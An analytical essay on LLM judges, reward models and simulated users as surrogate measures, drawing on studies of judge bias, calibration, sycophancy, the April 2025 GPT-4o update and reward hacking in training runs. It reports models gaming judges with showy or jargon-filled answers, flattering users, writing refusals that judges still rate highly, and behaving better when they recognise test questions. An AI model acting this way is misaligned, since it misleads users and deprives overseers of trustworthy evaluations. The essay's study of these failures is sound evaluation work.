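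An LLM judge's score is a proxy surrogate, because only the quality of the answer affects users. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) therefore treat the score and the outcome as parallel measurements of the same answer. They name the surrogate paradox as a risk.

Applying VanderWeele's conditions for proxies to LLM judges, with answer quality as the mediator, is a direct inference. The condition most likely to fail is that a higher score must mean better answers. It fails when a change raises the judge's scores without improving the answers.

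### How a judge can reverse the sign

Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that the judge passes or fails it. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If a share p of a version's answers are good, the judge's pass rate is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the judge is equally accurate on the old version (0) and the new one (1), subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

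q₁ − q₀ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the first factor is 0.85, so the judge's estimate of every difference is 15% too small but has the correct sign.

The estimated difference between two versions can change sign if the judge is less accurate on one of them. In an example from Schultzberg, the new version is better, but its style makes the judge miss slightly more of its good answers.

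| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 63% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A true gain of 2.0 percentage points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. The equal-accuracy formula would give a gain of 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.70 points. But sensitivity is three points lower, and this affects the 65% of answers that are good, so it subtracts 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, leaving 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25.

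A larger test set does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the −0.25 more precise. Schultzberg calculates that for a true gain from 60% to 61.6%, a test gives the wrong sign 58% of the time with 1,000 items per version and about 99% of the time with 100,000.

In these examples, the judge would lead a team to discard a good change. A judge slightly biased toward the new version can instead lead the team to adopt a bad one. Suppose the share of good answers falls from 65% to 63%, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.93 for the new answers and 0.90 for the old ones. The pass rate then rises by 0.19 points.

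Schultzberg also shows that if a team knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

Landesberg and Narayan found that when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, its calibrated scores were too high by 0.065 on average.

A team can correct the bias by having people label answers from both versions, but this takes a lot of labels. To measure a three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point, the team would need about 2,000 good answers from each version, which means labeling more than 3,000 from each. That many labels would let the team compare the versions without a judge, with a standard error of about 1.2 points.

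### Calibrating a judge against better labels

Landesberg and Narayan's method needs fewer labels because it checks only the judge's average error. It has three steps:

1. A better but more expensive rater labels a small share of the existing system's answers. The team uses these labels to fit a curve f that converts judge scores into predicted labels. The curve can also depend on the length of the answer, since judges often favour long ones.
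2. The judge scores many answers from each new system, and the team converts the scores with the same curve.
3. The better rater labels a small sample from each new system, perhaps 50 to 200 answers, to check that the predictions are right on average.

The third step uses the fact that, for any system, the true average minus the predicted average equals E[Y − f(S)], where Y is the better rater's label and f(S) is the prediction of Y from the surrogate score S. If this is zero for both the old and new systems, the predicted difference between them has the right size and sign. This condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion because errors on individual answers may cancel.

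The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Five systems answered them: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with another random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system set up to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers.

The better rater was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, but not that either model's scores predict what happens to people.

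Raw judge scores ranked 91% of pairs of systems correctly, and calibrated scores that allowed for length ranked 94% correctly. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad system, which made the task easier. Calibration mattered much more for estimating each system's average quality. None of the 95% confidence intervals from raw scores contained the true average, while about 95% of those from the calibrated method did.

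When checked on the four other systems, the curve fitted to the original model worked for three but overrated the fourth, the unhelpful system, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error did not change the system's rank. A small sample can reveal an error that large. But if the errors on individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 100 would often miss a bias of 0.02, because the standard error is also 0.02. Even a bias that small could determine which of two prompt wordings is chosen.

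The method also requires labelled answers that resemble those in the test. In a second experiment, with 9,999 pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan compared it with an older correction that takes the equation for q and solves it for p. Their method had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the older one. But when they lowered the share of positive labels in the calibration sample from about 51% to 30%, their method was off by 0.14, while the older one remained almost unbiased.

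Checking each new system against better labels works only if those labels arrive quickly. An expert can rate 100 answers in a day or two, but if the true outcome is whether users are better off a year later, the check takes a year.

### Simulated users

Some teams use language models to replace users as well as raters. They give a model a description of a person and one version of a product, and ask it to predict what the person would do. Persson adapts surrogate theory to find out when such predictions correctly estimate the effect of a product change on real people.

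The framework shares two assumptions with the surrogate index. First, the simulated responses must meet Prentice's criterion among people with the same profile. Second, the relation between simulated and real responses must be the same in the data used to learn it and in the new simulated experiment.

Prentice's criterion can hold even if the simulation is badly wrong. Suppose a simulation always predicts a click rate of 5% for an old headline and 6% for a new one, while real readers click 4% and 3% of the time. Anyone who knows the simulated rate can tell which headline it belongs to, so also knowing the headline adds nothing to a prediction of real clicks, and the criterion holds exactly. A team that has data on real readers can correct the predictions by converting 5% to 4% and 6% to 3%.

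Suppose the simulation predicts 6% for a third headline. The conversion gives 3%, but the earlier data contain no evidence that this is right for an untested headline. The example is an inference from the framework, but it agrees with Persson's conclusion that, in general, nobody can verify the effect of a new treatment without human outcomes.

Persson's test checks the first assumption against data from a past experiment. It compares the average real response with the average calibrated prediction in each arm. A clear difference refutes the assumption, but a simulation that passes may still miss a new way in which the next treatment affects people.

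The paper illustrates this with artificial data. For the treatments used in calibration, the estimate was 0.12 too high, against a true effect of 0.30. For a new treatment with a direct effect, it was 0.14 too low, against a true effect of 0.72. The illustration is weak because the relative error was larger for the calibration treatments, but the logical point does not depend on this example.

Persson analyzed 417 Upworthy experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Real readers' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. Averaging ten GPT-4o-mini predictions per headline gave an estimated drop of 0.045 points, which two flexible calibration methods increased to 0.079 and 0.072. Persson describes the gap as closed because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the calibrated estimates were still about a third smaller than the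 real drop.

Using simulated users to estimate a long-term outcome relies on two surrogates in a row. Simulated clicks must predict real clicks, and real clicks must predict the long-term outcome, such as whether people still value the product next year.

### Higher scores without better answers

The best-documented problem with judges and ratings is that a change can raise the score without improving the answers, or while making them worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers trained a model to answer legal questions using a proxy for answer quality as the reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%.

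By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

In this case, the surrogate improved and the true outcome got worse, which meets two parts of the definition of the surrogate paradox. The third part is doubtful because the correlation between the proxy reward and accuracy stayed near zero during training, so the reward may have been uninformative from the start.

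Flattery can also raise ratings while making outcomes worse, and it is harder to notice because people themselves rate flattering answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of flattering AI replies in two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and then read an AI reply that either supported the narrator or did not. In the other, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

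In both experiments, people rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality. But they were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later reported three experiments with 2,405 people in total and again found that even one conversation with a flattering model reduced this willingness.

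This result comes close to a surrogate paradox, though Cheng and colleagues do not present it as one. Flattery raised the rating, treated here as the surrogate, but lowered willingness to repair the relationship, treated as the true outcome. The paradox also requires that higher-rated advice normally goes with more willingness to repair, which is plausible but would need separate evidence. The study also measured willingness as a stated intention, which people may not act on.

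A model could also raise its score by recognising test questions and answering them more carefully than it answers users. The test would then measure how the model behaves in tests, and the higher score would not come from any improvement that users receive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

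OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The offline tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No test before release measured flattery specifically. OpenAI trusted the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

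OpenAI does not describe the episode as a surrogate paradox. The table compares its account with the definition.

| Part of the definition | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The update improved the surrogate | Good offline results and a favourable A/B test, without figures |
| The surrogate goes with better outcomes | User ratings are "often useful", and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong |
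| The update made the true outcome worse | OpenAI judged the behaviour harmful enough to withdraw it, but reports no measured decline in any outcome |

The update is therefore a strong but unproven candidate for the surrogate paradox. The third part is the weakest, because OpenAI's evidence of harm is its own judgement of the model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make that judgement more credible, since they show that flattery can earn higher ratings while affecting people badly, but they tested other models and a narrower outcome.

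If the update did harm users, the most likely mechanism is that flattery raised their ratings directly. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The episode also shows that an A/B test may not measure the true outcome, though a rule for deciding which changes need a test relies on it doing so. OpenAI's A/B tests measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. These are also surrogates, and flattery can improve all of them.

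### General ability and hidden losses

The other two routes to the surrogate paradox are confounding and failed monotonicity. The evidence for them in AI systems is weaker.

Benchmark scores may correlate strongly with human preferences across models because general ability improves both. Suppose that a model's benchmark score is G + C and its usefulness is G − 0.2C, where G is general ability and C is training aimed narrowly at the benchmark. If the standard deviation across models is 10 for G and 1 for C, the correlation between score and usefulness is 0.99. Yet a developer who raises C by 1 raises the score by 1 and lowers usefulness by 0.2.

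The numbers are invented, but the argument is close to one that Schultzberg makes. He argues that comparing very different models and then applying the result to small product changes is an extreme form of pooling dissimilar changes. His demonstration also uses an artificial example.

In the Meta results described earlier, the score was misleading for comparisons between tiers of models but worked better within a tier, so those results do not fit this example.

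An average improvement can also hide losses for some users. Suppose that a more agreeable chatbot raises satisfaction from 80% to 84% among the nine in ten users who want casual conversation, and lowers it from 80% to 60% among the one in ten who need help with a serious decision. Average satisfaction rises from 80% to 81.6%. If a bad answer does ten times as much damage to a user in the second group, the change is harmful overall.

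In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit all of its 500 million weekly users, but it gave no results for separate groups. Cheng and colleagues found that controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the effect of flattery. The harm in their experiments therefore seems to have been widespread rather than confined to a few people.

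Landesberg and Narayan's check would miss such losses because it measures only the average error. They suggest checking separately at different levels of the predicted score, which can reveal errors that cancel out in the average. A team that suspects harm to a particular group would have to collect labels from that group.

### Training against a reward model

A reward model predicts human approval of a chatbot's answers. During training, the chatbot generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers update the chatbot to make the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also use an LLM judge to score the answers.

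In an ordinary test, a team uses the score only to evaluate a change it has already chosen, but in training the score determines the change. After thousands of small updates, the chatbot may give kinds of answers that were at first too rare for anyone to notice.

A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηS), where S is its score, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number η measures how much training has taken place. As η increases,

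rate of change of the average score = Var(S)
rate of change of the average outcome = Cov(S, Y)

where the variance and covariance are those among the answers the chatbot currently gives. A variance cannot be negative, so the average score never falls. The outcome improves only as long as higher-scoring answers tend to be better ones.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) states a similar condition. Under simplifying assumptions, training on a proxy should improve an expert's ratings if the proxy and the ratings are positively correlated on the relevant prompts. But training changes the model's answers, so an initially positive correlation can become negative.

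Suppose a chatbot can give three kinds of answer. Poor answers have a score of 0 and an outcome of 0. Good ones have a score of 6 and an outcome of 8. Showy ones, which look impressive but contain mistakes, have a score of 8 and an outcome of 3.

| η | Poor | Good | Showy | Average score | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2% | 91% | 7% | 6.0 | 7.5 |
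| 2 | 0% | 64% | 36% | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 7.6 | 4.0 |

At first, training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, so the score and the outcome rise together. Once the poor answers are gone, the score can rise further only if showy answers replace good ones. A team that checked 100 answers before training would have a 90% chance of seeing no showy answers, and would probably conclude that the score was an excellent surrogate.

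Whether this is a surrogate paradox depends on the comparison. Training to η = 3 gives a better outcome than no training, but continuing from η = 1 to η = 3 raises the score and lowers the outcome, after the two had risen together.

### Evidence from training runs

Gao and colleagues (2023) found this pattern with learned reward models. As training continued, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the last.

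In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with LLM judges. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and more expensive model, grade the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by almost 22 percentage points from its peak. If we take the stronger judge as the measure of quality, the later part of each run was a treatment that improved the surrogate, the training judge's score, and worsened the outcome. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, so describing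 it in terms of surrogates is an inference.

In the later part of the medical run, on about 40% of all criteria, the training judge passed answers that the stronger judge had failed. Training had moved the model toward answers on which the training judge's specificity was low. The training itself therefore caused the difference in accuracy between versions, which was accidental in Schultzberg's example.

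Yang and colleagues reduced the problem but did not remove it. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by two points on the medical questions and seven points on the scientific ones. The score on the scientific questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

The stronger judge is also only a surrogate. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in it could not make its score fall while the other judge's score rises. They cannot fully rule out a bias that changes as the answers change, but the kinds of criteria the judges disagreed on suggest that the decline was real.

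Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that such a bias can be very large. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some reasoned step by step before giving a score, and others scored immediately. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the strong model almost equally well.

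They then trained chatbots against each kind of judge. With the judges that scored immediately, the strong model's ratings eventually fell while the training judge's rose. With the reasoning judges, both ratings rose, but the chatbots had learned to write answers that refused the user's request and still led the judge to give them high marks.

GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, also overrated these answers. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. Two judges can therefore share a weakness, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that the answers are good.

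Richer feedback may delay the problem. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a reward model trained only on an expert model's numerical scores became misleading within 200 training steps. Updating it with new scores corrected it temporarily, but further training exploited the updated version just as quickly. A reward model also trained on the expert's written comments stayed reliable for longer.

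A team can optimise against a score without training a model. If it rewrites a prompt 50 times and keeps the highest-scoring version, it is also selecting changes by their effect on the surrogate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares how training, selection and prompt revision can exploit a flawed score. In one example, a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, exploiting the score produced a pass rate of 100%, compared with 68.1% for the clean baseline.

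The paper notes that such results do not come from a controlled comparison, so they cannot show which kind of optimisation is most dangerous. They do suggest that a team should keep separate records for changes selected for their high scores and changes made for other reasons. A rule for releasing changes without an A/B test may work for the second kind but fail for the first.
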